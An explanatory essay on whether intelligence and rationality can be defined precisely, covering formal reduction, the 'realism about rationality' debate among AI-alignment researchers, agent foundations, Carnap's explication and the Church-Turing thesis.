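# Can Intelligence and Rationality Be Defined Precisely?

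## What would it mean to define intelligence or rationality precisely?

English speakers often use the words "intelligence" and "rationality" to judge how well someone thinks. They call a child intelligent for learning to read early, or a mechanic for finding a fault that three others missed. They call it rational to check the forecast before a long hike, and irrational to keep paying for a gym you never visit. The words overlap in meaning, but an intelligent person can still act irrationally, as when a gifted mathematician is hopeless with money. Most people use both words confidently, and largely agree on when they apply, without having a definition of either. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many definitions, some of them mathematical, but still disagree about whether an exact one exists.

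### The everyday concepts

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a count of about seventy definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that more effort would merge them into one. He instead lists features of intelligence, each a matter of degree: learning and solving problems, adapting and picking up skills, planning and reaching goals, knowing and understanding things, reasoning abstractly, and doing all this with limited resources.

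Machines can have some of these features without others, so people who agree about which of their friends are clever may disagree about whether a machine is intelligent. One team that studied GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, judged from the breadth and depth of its abilities that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete artificial general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such models, said that AI systems were not as smart as a house cat because they planned badly and did not understand the world. Nguyen thinks such verdicts clash because people use one word for different facets of intelligence, and that separate words would make the disagreement easier to sort out. That is probably right, but separate words won't settle factual questions such as whether a system can plan.

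Rationality has clearer internal divisions than intelligence. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs well on the evidence, and someone who reads a forecast of heavy rain but still expects a dry day fails at it. Instrumental rationality is choosing well given one's beliefs and aims. Someone who expects rain and wants to stay dry, but leaves the umbrella at home, is instrumentally irrational. Either failure can occur alone. For example, a man who believes in vampires on no evidence and hangs garlic in his windows to keep them out is choosing sensibly given what he believes and wants.

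Philosophers also distinguish structural from substantive rationality, a division that cuts across the previous one. Structural rationality, or coherence, means having attitudes that fit together, while substantive rationality means responding to reasons. In an example of incoherence from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), you believe that you are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that you have overcooked the eggs. Intentions can also be incoherent, as when you intend to shop for groceries today and believe that this requires getting on your bike now, but don't intend to get on it. Someone who believes in astrology, or who stakes their life savings on a horse race, may have coherent attitudes but lacks adequate reason for what they believe or do.

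Coherence is the easier of the two to express mathematically, because an observer can often detect incoherence from the form of a person's attitudes alone. Suppose you intend to go to medical school, believe that you must sit the entrance exam to get in, and do not intend to sit it. Anyone can see the problem without knowing anything else about you. But to judge whether medical school is a reasonable plan, they would have to know what you know about your chances, the costs and whether you would enjoy the work. Similarly, people with opposite politics can agree that it is irrational to believe both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate, even if they disagree about which belief should go.

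Coherence rules out rather little. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. He could restore consistency by dropping the first belief or by concluding that he can fly. For this reason, many philosophers treat coherence as a separate demand that gives Ali no reason to believe anything in particular. A mathematical theory of consistent belief could therefore be exact and correct and still miss much of what people mean when they call Ali irrational.

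### What a formal reduction is

A formal reduction is a mathematical account of an informal concept that states, in more basic terms, what the concept amounts to in every case. When philosophers say that one thing reduces to another, they mean that the second is in some sense prior to the first or more fundamental, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains. Defining intelligence as cleverness would not be a reduction, because cleverness is no more basic than intelligence.

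The textbook case is temperature in a gas. People knew hot from cold by touch, and later by thermometer, long before anyone knew what the difference consisted in. Experiments had established that for one mole of an ideal gas (a fixed, very large number *N* of molecules) pressure, volume and absolute temperature obey the law *PV* = *RT*, where *R* is a constant. Now picture the gas as molecules flying about and bouncing off the walls of a box. Mechanics then gives *PV* = (2/3)*Nu*, where *u* is the average kinetic energy of a molecule's movement from place to place. The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal, and

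*u* = (3/2)(*R*/*N*)*T*.

When the absolute temperature of a gas doubles, so does the average energy of its molecules. A physicist can use this link to derive the gas law from mechanics and to explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often.

Ernest Nagel, whose philosophical account of reduction became the standard one, described reduction as deriving the laws of one area from a theory built for another. According to Anderson's summary in *The Reduction of Theories*, he also warned that a reduction alters or extends the use of its key terms. For example, a metal railing on a winter morning feels colder than a wooden one beside it, but a thermometer shows that they are the same temperature. Anyone who accepts the physicist's concept of temperature accepts that touch was a poor guide here. So a precise definition may overrule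 some of the judgements that people started with. Rudolf Carnap's "explication", which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes, allows for this. It is hard to know how many judgements a definition may overrule before it defines a different concept altogether.

Paul Needham, a philosopher at Stockholm, disputes even this textbook case. He argues that a proper statement of the reducing theory has to include every condition the derivation needs, and that once it does, gas temperature does not reduce to average molecular energy. The derivation above does depend on such a condition, because it assumes that the gas is in equilibrium. His objection is about whether the equation gives the whole nature of temperature or only a relation that holds in suitable circumstances, and does not refute the equation itself. The same doubt can arise about any formula for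 intelligence.

Reductions also vary in strength, as chess shows. The weakest is a criterion, a rule for scoring success. One example is the Elo rating system, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. If player A leads player B by *d* points, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The rating is exact and useful, but it depends only on results, so the same rule applies to a grandmaster, a computer program and a cheat. It doesn't explain why strong players win or how to build a strong player.

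A theory explains what produces the success. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described chess as a tree in which each position branches into all the positions that one legal move can reach. Each branch ends in a finished game, which is a win, a loss or a draw. Working backwards from these results, and assuming that each side picks its best move, gives every position a value. This explains what makes a move good and why looking ahead helps, but not how a grandmaster finds the move in seconds. The whole tree is far too large for any machine to build, so the theory falls short of a design, which is a recipe for making something that plays. Working programs cut the search short and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

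In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want to know exactly what problem an AI system is supposed to solve and exactly why that system should be expected to solve it. Using chess as an example, they argue that a definition of checkmate is not enough for this, and that without the game tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. Engineers can still build systems without such a theory. As Nguyen observes, they have built today's AI systems largely by trial and measurement, with limited understanding of how or why they work. So someone who claims to have "defined intelligence" might have a way to score it, an explanation of it or a way to make it, and could have any one of these without the others.

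### The possible answers

Intelligence might turn out to have one formal nature, as computation did. In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that some of his colleagues were assuming this. *Something like realism about rationality* quotes him as saying that they took reasoning and intelligence to be "more like momentum than like [evolutionary] fitness".

Or one word might cover several precise concepts. "Heavy", for example, can refer to mass or weight. On Earth the two correspond so reliably that shoppers never need to distinguish them. But an astronaut on the Moon keeps her mass and loses most of her weight, so we can't say whether she is still as heavy until we specify which we mean.

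A concept can also be useful without having an exact boundary. No exact population separates a town from a city, but planners and tourists still find both words useful. Nguyen's list of features treats intelligence roughly this way. He writes that terms like intelligence and understanding do not work in AI the way mass and charge work in physics, because their meanings depend on context and researchers keep revising them as new systems appear.

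The rules people follow in using a word may contradict each other in some cases. One example is the phrase "what the group prefers". With two options, a majority vote settles it. But suppose three friends rank three restaurants. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences therefore can't both match the majority's on every pair and run in order from best to worst, and learning more about the friends would not resolve the conflict.

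Different parts of a concept may get different answers, and philosophers have argued in some detail about whether rationality has one nature or several. Benjamin Kiesewetter has proposed to reduce coherence to reasons. On his view, a set of attitudes is incoherent when, whatever your situation, your reasons fail to support at least one of them. That fits plain contradictions, since no evidence supports both a claim and its denial. Critics look for incoherent sets in which every attitude is permissible. Suppose your evidence allows a confidence of either 0.60 or 0.61 that it will rain, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 that it won't. If you choose 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, each number is allowed, but they add up to more than one. A defender can reply that evidence never leaves such latitude. That would save the reduction, but it requires a strong claim about evidence.

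Other philosophers argue in the opposite direction, that following your evidence is a kind of coherence because your evidence is part of your mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a baseball fan who honestly overrates the signs that her team will win. Her belief goes beyond what her evidence supports, but no two of her attitudes conflict in any ordinary sense. Some philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence, a usage much less popular among those who study belief than among those who study action. All these philosophers disagree despite knowing the same examples. On balance, the rain and baseball cases do appear to be as they seem. If they are, the reduction to a single notion fails, and "rationality" refers to at least two things.

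None of this shows that a concept can never be formalised, though people easily slide to that conclusion from the fact that nobody has formalised it yet. Edgar Allan Poe made this mistake in an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that toured Europe and America. He compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which gears can carry out each step because it follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, Poe reasoned, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is even less determined, so no mechanism could play the game. Soares and Fallenstein find the essay remarkably sophisticated for its time. But Poe had no idea how a machine might choose among moves, and he took that as proof that none could. Shannon later supplied the idea with his tree.

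Seventy competing definitions of intelligence are evidence that defining it is hard, and some evidence that there is no single thing to define. Showing that it can't be defined requires a different kind of argument, such as a proof that the conditions on the concept conflict, as they do for the three friends. Optimists also need a further argument, because past success in defining one difficult idea mathematically is a weak reason to expect success with the next.

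### Agent foundations

Much of the recent argument comes from agent foundations, the attempt to understand agents mathematically. An agent is, roughly, anything that models its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. The field takes its name from a paper by Soares and Fallenstein, which sets out a research plan for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute gave the paper its present title in July 2016 to help distinguish this agenda from a second one it was starting. The field remains small. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference in March 2026, planned for about 35 people.

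Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), compares the hoped-for result to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the mathematical account of computation from the 1930s. He notes that his colleagues in agent foundations pursue different goals. Some study what an ideal agent should do, others study which systems count as agents at all, and others look for designs that are safe or limited in principle. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes the goal of the work as finding out what is impossible and what is necessary for an AI system whose aims match ours, and eventually designing safe systems on that basis.

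Precision matters because testing may not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which a program used simulated evolution to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This met the criterion for success, and no engineer had thought to exclude it. Soares and Fallenstein expect stranger solutions from systems more capable than their designers, so they want to use theory to predict how such systems will behave.

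But a theory of this type describes agents that are ideal or much more capable than any person, while people learned the words "intelligent" and "rational" from ordinary examples, such as parents, classmates and dogs. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair accepts that the powerful agents he studies do not exist yet, and says that he can hardly imagine an experiment that would help. He is encouraged by the theory of computation, which people could work out without first building the machines. A commenter replies that computation may be an exception, and that many other intuitive ideas have never been formalised as neatly. The commenter also points out that researchers can already study human beings, as well as AI systems that anyone can question cheaply. The second point seems stronger. Even if Altair is right that nobody can test a theory of ideal agents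 on an ideal agent, the theory would still need to give some account of imperfect ones, since they are the only cases in which anyone can check whether it describes intelligence or something else.

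## What do researchers disagree about when they argue over "realism about rationality"?

Ngo's remark about momentum and fitness comes from a September 2018 essay in which he named his colleagues' outlook "realism about rationality". He thought that people who held this outlook rarely noticed that they did, and his doubts about it were closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations. The essay drew long replies, some more than a year later, and it emerged that people who argued for or against realism meant different things by it.

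### Momentum and fitness

Ngo thought that intelligence was probably more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. This formula covers bowling balls and planets alike, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is roughly how well equipped an organism is to leave descendants. Biologists need the concept, but Ngo pointed out that they can't write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. For example, thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but harms it in a desert, and how much it helps also depends on the fox's diet, parasites and rivals. An equation that allowed for all this would have to describe the whole animal and its surroundings.

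Ngo listed nine ideas that seem natural to a realist, someone who thinks rationality is more like momentum. Among them are that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, and that there is an ideal theory of how to make decisions. Two others are that a given body of evidence supports one objectively right degree of confidence, even for a thinker with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even if they never do any harm. Ngo did not claim that all nine ideas were false. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world in general, but thought intelligence was less suited to this than most subjects, whereas a realist would think it was more suited.

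The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already defined a simple theory that might have proved Ngo wrong. The theory, AIXI, describes an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Ngo did not count it because it works by brute force. He compared it to using physics to explain biology. Everything in a rabbit obeys the laws of physics, but someone who knew only those laws wouldn't know why rabbits have long ears.

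The essay grew out of an argument about morality between Ngo and a friend. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, and that he could live with some contradictions among them. The friend replied that this was like feeling that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and adopting that as an axiom, and that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he became vastly more intelligent. Ngo answered that a much more intelligent mind could still be a patchwork, and that there may be "no canonical way" to scale him up. For example, one more intelligent version of Ngo might keep his loyalty to his friends and give up on impartiality, while another might do the reverse.

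### Replies to the essay

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, disagreed with Ngo about fitness. She replied that it is well defined because it means the expected number of descendants, and that biologists study it with mathematical models. She is right about the definition, but Ngo had asked for an equation in terms of more basic traits. Similarly, a shop's profit is exactly its income minus its costs, but no simple formula predicts it from the floor plan and the stock list. Fitness can have an exact definition without a simple account of what produces it, and the same could be true of intelligence.

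Kosoy also argued that the messiness of brains is a poor guide to how messy a general theory of intelligence would be. A general theory should be simpler than a full description of any one thing it covers, just as the theory of planets is simpler than a description of the Earth with all its coastlines. Brains contain many accidents of evolution and of biological material, which a theory of intelligence could leave out. This weakens Ngo's argument, which relied partly on how messy human and animal minds are. But a theory can also be simple because it has little in it, like a very short general theory of furniture that would not help anyone build a chair.

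Kosoy expects more than that from a theory of intelligence, though not exact predictions of what an agent will do. She compares it to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as they get larger. A programmer who learns that a timetabling problem belongs to a hard class knows not to expect a method that is both fast and exact in every case, but still has to write the program. Kosoy was not sure it made sense to ask whether such a theory would be closer to momentum or to fitness.

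Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, agreed with Ngo more than Ngo had expected. He did not think there was a true rationality or a true decision theory out there in the world. He worked on agent foundations because he was confused about what people use such words to describe, and he thought AI safety work was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. In a later review, he called Ngo's description of realism a straw man of the view it was meant to capture. His own position was closer to "rationality is like fitness", and he pointed out that fitness is part of a very successful theory. He argued that people who notice the similarities among animals should want to discover evolution, even if its concepts are less tidy than those of physics.

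Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that an untidy theory would be useful enough. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits that compute it. Engineers can stack many such layers to make a search engine, but only because each layer is so reliable. Shah argued that an imprecise theory lets people draw conclusions about closely related things but little else. For example, a doctor who knows that bacteria evolve can infer that overusing antibiotics will breed resistance. Shah thought the gap between MIRI's theories and a working AI system was wider than this, because the theories would first have to change how engineers do machine learning. He suggested that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that have taken them, rather than what makes animals fit in general.

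Daniel Filan, who accepted a form of realism, replied that people build on imprecise theories all the time. Management advice makes firms more productive, and theories of liberty guided the founders of some governments. He added that designers can allow for faults in the layer below, which is why a computer keeps working when a few transistors fail. Shah considered the firms and governments only one step away from the theories behind them. He agreed that known margins of error would help, as they do with transistors, but he would be surprised if a theory of rationality came with margins narrow enough to use. His worry seems fair, since an engineer must know roughly how often transistors fail to plan for their failure.

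Demski was hoping for a different type of confidence, the type sought in computer security. A designer there needs an argument that depends on few assumptions, each of them very likely, but doesn't need an exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions must be about the system that engineers actually build, and that a theory several steps removed from it would not supply them. The two agreed that they disagreed about whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to support many layers of further work.

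By this point "realism" had several meanings. Filan used it for the claim that thinkers with limited resources can be described by a theory about as neat as electromagnetism. He contrasted this with a theory no more precise than current explanations of why England industrialised first. Demski had already rejected the idea of a true rationality, but he rejected Filan's alternative too. These positions are compatible because a theory can be much better than our explanations of the Industrial Revolution and still fall well short of electromagnetism. *Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes Ngo's doubt that the theory exists from Shah's doubt that it would help anyone align an AI system. It also raises the possibility that an exact theory would be hard to apply to systems built without it.

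### The limiting case

In 2020 Ngo conceded that he had conflated understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. He used electricity as an example. An electrician who understands how electricity functions can use Ohm's law, which says that voltage is current times resistance, to work out that a 12-volt battery will drive 3 amps through a 4-ohm lamp, without knowing what a current is. The nature of electricity turned out to be a flow of electrons, and knowing this helps with cases that are puzzling in terms of circuits alone. Ngo had thought that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but Demski's review persuaded him that it was trying to find the nature of intelligence first.

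Ngo still objected to MIRI's method, which he thought was mostly to study what happens as intelligence increases without limit. He doubted that "perfect rationality" was a coherent idea. He compared it to a perfectly fit animal, which would presumably live forever and have endless offspring, and thought Darwin would have learned little by trying to picture one. Ngo mentioned Thomas Malthus's reasoning about how populations behave in the long run as a possible counterexample, but he thought the discovery of evolution probably owed more to particular observations of plants and animals. He came to see the core disagreement as how much we can learn about the AI systems people are worried about from the limiting case of very high intelligence.

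Demski replied that the field had inherited the idea of a perfect reasoner from older decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. His example was logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that haven't yet been proved or refuted. It still needs a massive amount of computing power, but it treats rationality as a way of improving rather than an ideal state. Ngo answered that if the ideal is incoherent, a limited version of it won't be much use.

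Demski defended the ideal by arguing that it had already proved useful. Probability theory began with gambling games and became a precise tool for statisticians. Physicists have had similar success with frictionless surfaces, because a puck on ice behaves almost like a puck without friction, and they can calculate the small difference. So an ideal can be very informative about real things that come close to it. Neither Ngo nor Demski had shown whether minds come close to a single ideal as they grow more intelligent.

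### Simple principles or many tools

Eight years before Ngo's essay, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked a related question in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010). They call intelligence intelligible to the extent that efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics, rather than requiring a collection of special-case tricks. They thought that if intelligence is intelligible, human-level AI is more likely to arrive suddenly through a conceptual breakthrough, and people have a better chance of designing systems transparent enough to prove safe. If it isn't, they expected gradual progress and opaque systems.

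Salamon and colleagues drew part of their evidence from animals. If the principles of intelligence are simple, evolution should be able to make a cleverer animal by adding more of the same brain tissue. If intelligence is a collection of many separate tricks, more of the same tissue should not help, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the second half. The studies they cite found that larger brains go with greater intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in several distant lineages, including parrots, elephants, and the group that contains octopuses and squid, which suggests that it is not very hard to evolve, at least for an animal that already has a nervous system.

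Other evidence was less favourable. People are superb at seeing and navigating but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which suggests that evolution produces specific skills more easily than a general one. The history of AI included both general methods and special tricks, such as Google's PageRank algorithm for ranking search results. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility.

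Today's language models complicate the argument from brain size. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence can be understood in principle. But it grants that a model like ChatGPT, which engineers "grow" rather than write by hand, may have no short and complete description. Engineers know its general architecture, but not what the numbers inside the trained model do. So a simple process can produce a very complicated mind. Perhaps extra brain tissue helps because the brain's learning process is also simple, even if what it learns is a mass of special-case tricks.

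The economist Robin Hanson defends the many-tools view in *Irreducible Detail*. He accepts that we have general theories of what intelligence means, but he thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and that ordinary software gets smart in the same way. Codebreaking is similar, because there seems to be no general way to break every code, so codebreakers need to know many particular things about codes and their weaknesses. If intelligence works like this, there may be no powerful theory to discover that would put one AI project far ahead of the rest.

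The main reply to Hanson is that human intelligence is too flexible to be a collection of separate tools. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* points out that people with much the same genes as the makers of stone handaxes went on to build nuclear reactors, without evolving a special "nuclear reactor" area of the brain. A bee's brain suits it for life in a hive but not for building dams. Ngo had anticipated this argument in 2018. An animal can also be fit in a new environment, as rabbits were when settlers brought them to Australia, and nobody concludes that fitness has a simple formula. Tools can also combine, and Salamon and colleagues describe how people use mental machinery for visual images to handle abstract ideas. So building nuclear reactors is good evidence that human intelligence has some underlying order, but it doesn't show how simple that order is.

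### Altair and his critics

In the 2025 post where he said he could hardly imagine a useful experiment, Altair also tried to classify agent foundations as a subject. As he describes it, scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not match anything real. Altair and his colleagues want to understand agents, which are real, but by almost entirely mathematical means. He thinks early computer science was similar, though it did need some experience of the world. In his view, Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life suggested a computing machine, but people in Charles Babbage's time could have.

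The commenter who called computation a possible exception also thought that people choose their examples badly, because we hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and not about the far larger amount that never did. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed concepts that came from thought before experiment. Einstein, for example, reached relativity partly by thinking about what it means for two events to be simultaneous. Erwin Schrödinger predicted that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose parts do not simply repeat, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The first commenter answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them, and discarded many others.

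Both points seem right, so agent foundations has some good precedents but no comparable successes of its own. Altair replied that he constantly worries whether his assumptions fit reality, but that after three years or so he does not yet have a theory to test. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the discussion, did report a prediction that had apparently come true. He had expected language models to be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly generated computer programs without special training, because he thinks of the models as rough versions of an ideal predictor from the theory of computation, though he calls the connection very loose.

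Two commenters also questioned Altair's claim that Alan Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. They replied that Turing was trying to answer a question in pure mathematics, and that his work on machines came later. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. If the commenters are right, Turing still found a powerful concept by thinking, but he is a weaker precedent for people who set out to find one for a practical purpose.

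Mateusz Bagiński found the comparison with computation plausible but thought that agents might turn out to be more like living things and other complex systems. He mentioned Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal sixteen times as heavy as another uses only about eight times the energy. Researchers found the pattern by measurement and later derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body. If agents are like this, theorists will need observations to learn what they have to explain. Bagiński regards the question as open, which seems right for now.

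### Ngo's change of view

In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, Ngo said that his position had changed "dramatically over the last few years". He now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised, though he would have to reread his essay to know exactly how close. In particular, he thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

This was a reversal. In 2018, a commenter had compared realists to early astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles. Those astronomers were wrong, but the people who eventually found the right laws shared their faith in simple mathematics. Ngo had replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that sociologists studying what makes people happy would do better to run experiments than to write elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

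Ngo has not published a full account of why he changed his mind, but his other writing gives some reasons. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that the same ones apply to large and small agents. If so, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help people understand AI systems. He has been developing a theory on which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals. A man on a diet, for example, may want both to eat cake and to fit into his old suit, and compromise by eating cake only at weekends. Ngo argues that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so a theory of agents has to cover conflict within a mind as well as between minds.

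His views on ethics may have changed more gradually. He had once compared moral preferences to tastes in food. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), a post on his blog, presents moral progress mostly as a result of scientific progress, which gives people better concepts for restating their values. It leaves open whether this process could lead to many different outcomes or only one.

A critic could reply that scale-free principles leave out most of what we want to know. The ants in a colony cooperate because natural selection acts on the colony as a whole, but that doesn't explain how millions of unrelated people run a country with a space programme. The answer probably involves laws, money and schools, which ants don't have.

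Ngo says that coalitions and agents like AIXI become alike as their performance approaches perfection, but that coalitions are a much better model of realistic agents, even ones far more intelligent than people. So he now expects a general theory of agency, but still does not expect to understand realistic agents by studying perfect ones.

### Criterion, theory and design

Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate claims about criteria, theories and designs. Hardly anyone here denies that intelligence could have an exact criterion. Kosoy gives one for fitness, and Hanson accepts that we know in general terms what intelligence means. They mainly disagree about theory, in particular whether a few principles explain what makes agents succeed. Salamon and colleagues lean towards yes, Hanson leans towards no, and Ngo has moved from doubt to near belief. None of them has decisive evidence,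 though Ngo's doubts about the limiting case still look reasonable, because nobody has shown that real minds approach a single ideal.

Shah's objection mostly concerns design, and it could be correct even if a good theory exists. Engineers can build capable AI systems without a theory of intelligence, just as people made fire for thousands of years before they understood combustion. But Demski and Altair want a theory in order to make AI systems safe, which would require it to apply to the systems engineers actually build.

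## When has an everyday concept been made precise, and how was it shown to be right?

Ngo and his critics compared intelligence with momentum, fitness and computation, all of which people had already tried to define exactly. Logicians almost all accept one definition of what a person can calculate by following rules, but philosophers still disagree about what probability is, and the obvious definition of fitness sometimes wrongly predicts which competitor will win. The reasons some attempts went better than others help show what a definition of intelligence or rationality would need.

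### Carnap's tests

Rudolf Carnap thought that an explication could be better or worse but not strictly true or false, because a vague concept has no definite boundary for an exact one to match. He proposed four tests for comparing explications. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it for the purposes at hand. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use, and fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. It should also be simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that already meet the other tests.

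Carnap's example was "fish". People once used the word for more or less any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that covers only cold-blooded animals that have a backbone and keep their gills throughout life. Knowing that an animal is a fish in this sense lets people infer much more about its body than knowing that it lives in water, which is also true of jellyfish and dolphins. The new concept departs from the old one by excluding whales, which had been clear cases of fish, but it is much more fruitful.

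In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject. Someone puzzled by the ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, he argued, so a replacement won't help them. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, while an exact concept is like a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices of tissue. People who need thin slices are right to use the microtome instead. Carnap also thought that a better concept could sometimes remove the puzzle the old one had caused.

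Carnap's reply is a good defence of introducing new concepts, but it doesn't justify describing results about them in the old words. A mathematician might give "rational" a technical meaning and prove that every "rational" agent behaves in a certain way. Strawson could fairly ask whether the theorem has anything to do with what people mean when they call a friend irrational.

### Computation

Computation is the best example of an everyday concept that was successfully made precise. Mathematicians had long talked about "effective" or "mechanical" procedures, meaning methods that a person can follow by rote, such as long multiplication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective procedure has a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes an error, needs no equipment except pencil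 and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity. It may take any amount of time and paper. This description leaves "insight" and "ingenuity" undefined, though people could recognise an effective procedure in practice.

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed what they considered the main problem of mathematical logic, which was to find an effective procedure for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of words like "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable. Hilbert expected somebody to find one. To prove him wrong, a mathematician would have to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody had thought of yet, and so would need an exact definition of "effective procedure". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed definitions, and both concluded that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist.

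Turing started with a human clerk. At the time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper. She can tell only a finite number of symbols apart, see only a limited number of squares at once, and shift her attention only a limited distance at a time. Her next step depends only on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind, and only a finite number of states of mind matter. Any complicated operation consists of small steps, each of which changes at most one symbol.

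Turing then described a machine that could do the clerk's work. It has a paper tape instead of sheets, a scanner that can view and move across several squares at a time, and a finite number of internal settings instead of states of mind. What we now call a Turing machine is a simpler version that views one square and moves one square at a time. It can do everything the first machine does by taking more steps. To justify replacing states of mind with settings, Turing suggested that the clerk could stop after any step and leave herself a note about how to carry on. The note and the symbols on the paper would then completely determine what happened next.

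The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate by rote. Turing had shown that the thesis follows if his description of the clerk is right. The converse is easy to show, because a patient person can follow a Turing machine's instructions by hand. Turing did not think he had proved the thesis, since the description of the clerk relies on intuition, and he later said that a closely related claim had a status "something between a theorem and a definition". The logician Kurt Gödel objected in 1972 that a mind is always developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. That may be true of a mathematician over a lifetime, but the thesis covers only calculation by rote, which excludes inventing new methods.

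Church had used two other definitions of the same concept, one based on repeatedly substituting expressions for one another and one based on recursion, in which a function's later values depend on its earlier ones. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that these two definitions cover the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines cover them too. Other mathematicians proposed more definitions over the following decades, and these also turned out to be equivalent.

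This agreement is strong evidence, because people who start from such different ideas are unlikely to make the same mistake. But it did not convince everyone. Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis, although the two definitions cover the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel later asked what rules out a systematic error that all the definitions share. Emil Post, who had his own version, complained that Church, by calling the proposal a definition, was hiding a hypothesis that needed continual checking. Turing's account of the clerk partly answers these worries, because it gives a reason for the definitions to agree with the informal idea as well as with each other.

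An earlier candidate shows how such a definition can fail. In the 1920s mathematicians studied the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a clerk can calculate if she always knows how many times she will have to repeat a step before she starts repeating it. They include addition, multiplication, powers and most of the functions that people meet at school. Suppose we number the recipes for these functions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a new function whose value at *n* is one more than the result of following recipe *n* with *n* as the input. A clerk could calculate this function by rote, but it differs from the first function on the list at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, so it is not primitive recursive. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, points out that this is a valid mathematical proof even though "can calculate by rote" is an informal concept.

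The same trick doesn't work against Turing machines. Some of their programs run forever, and no effective procedure can separate these from all the programs that finish. A clerk who tried to run program *n* on *n* and add one might therefore never get an answer, so her instructions would not define a new function that she could calculate. Turing's definition also doesn't depend on the exact details of the machine. A machine that has more tapes, uses more symbols or reads more squares at once may work faster, but it can't calculate anything new.

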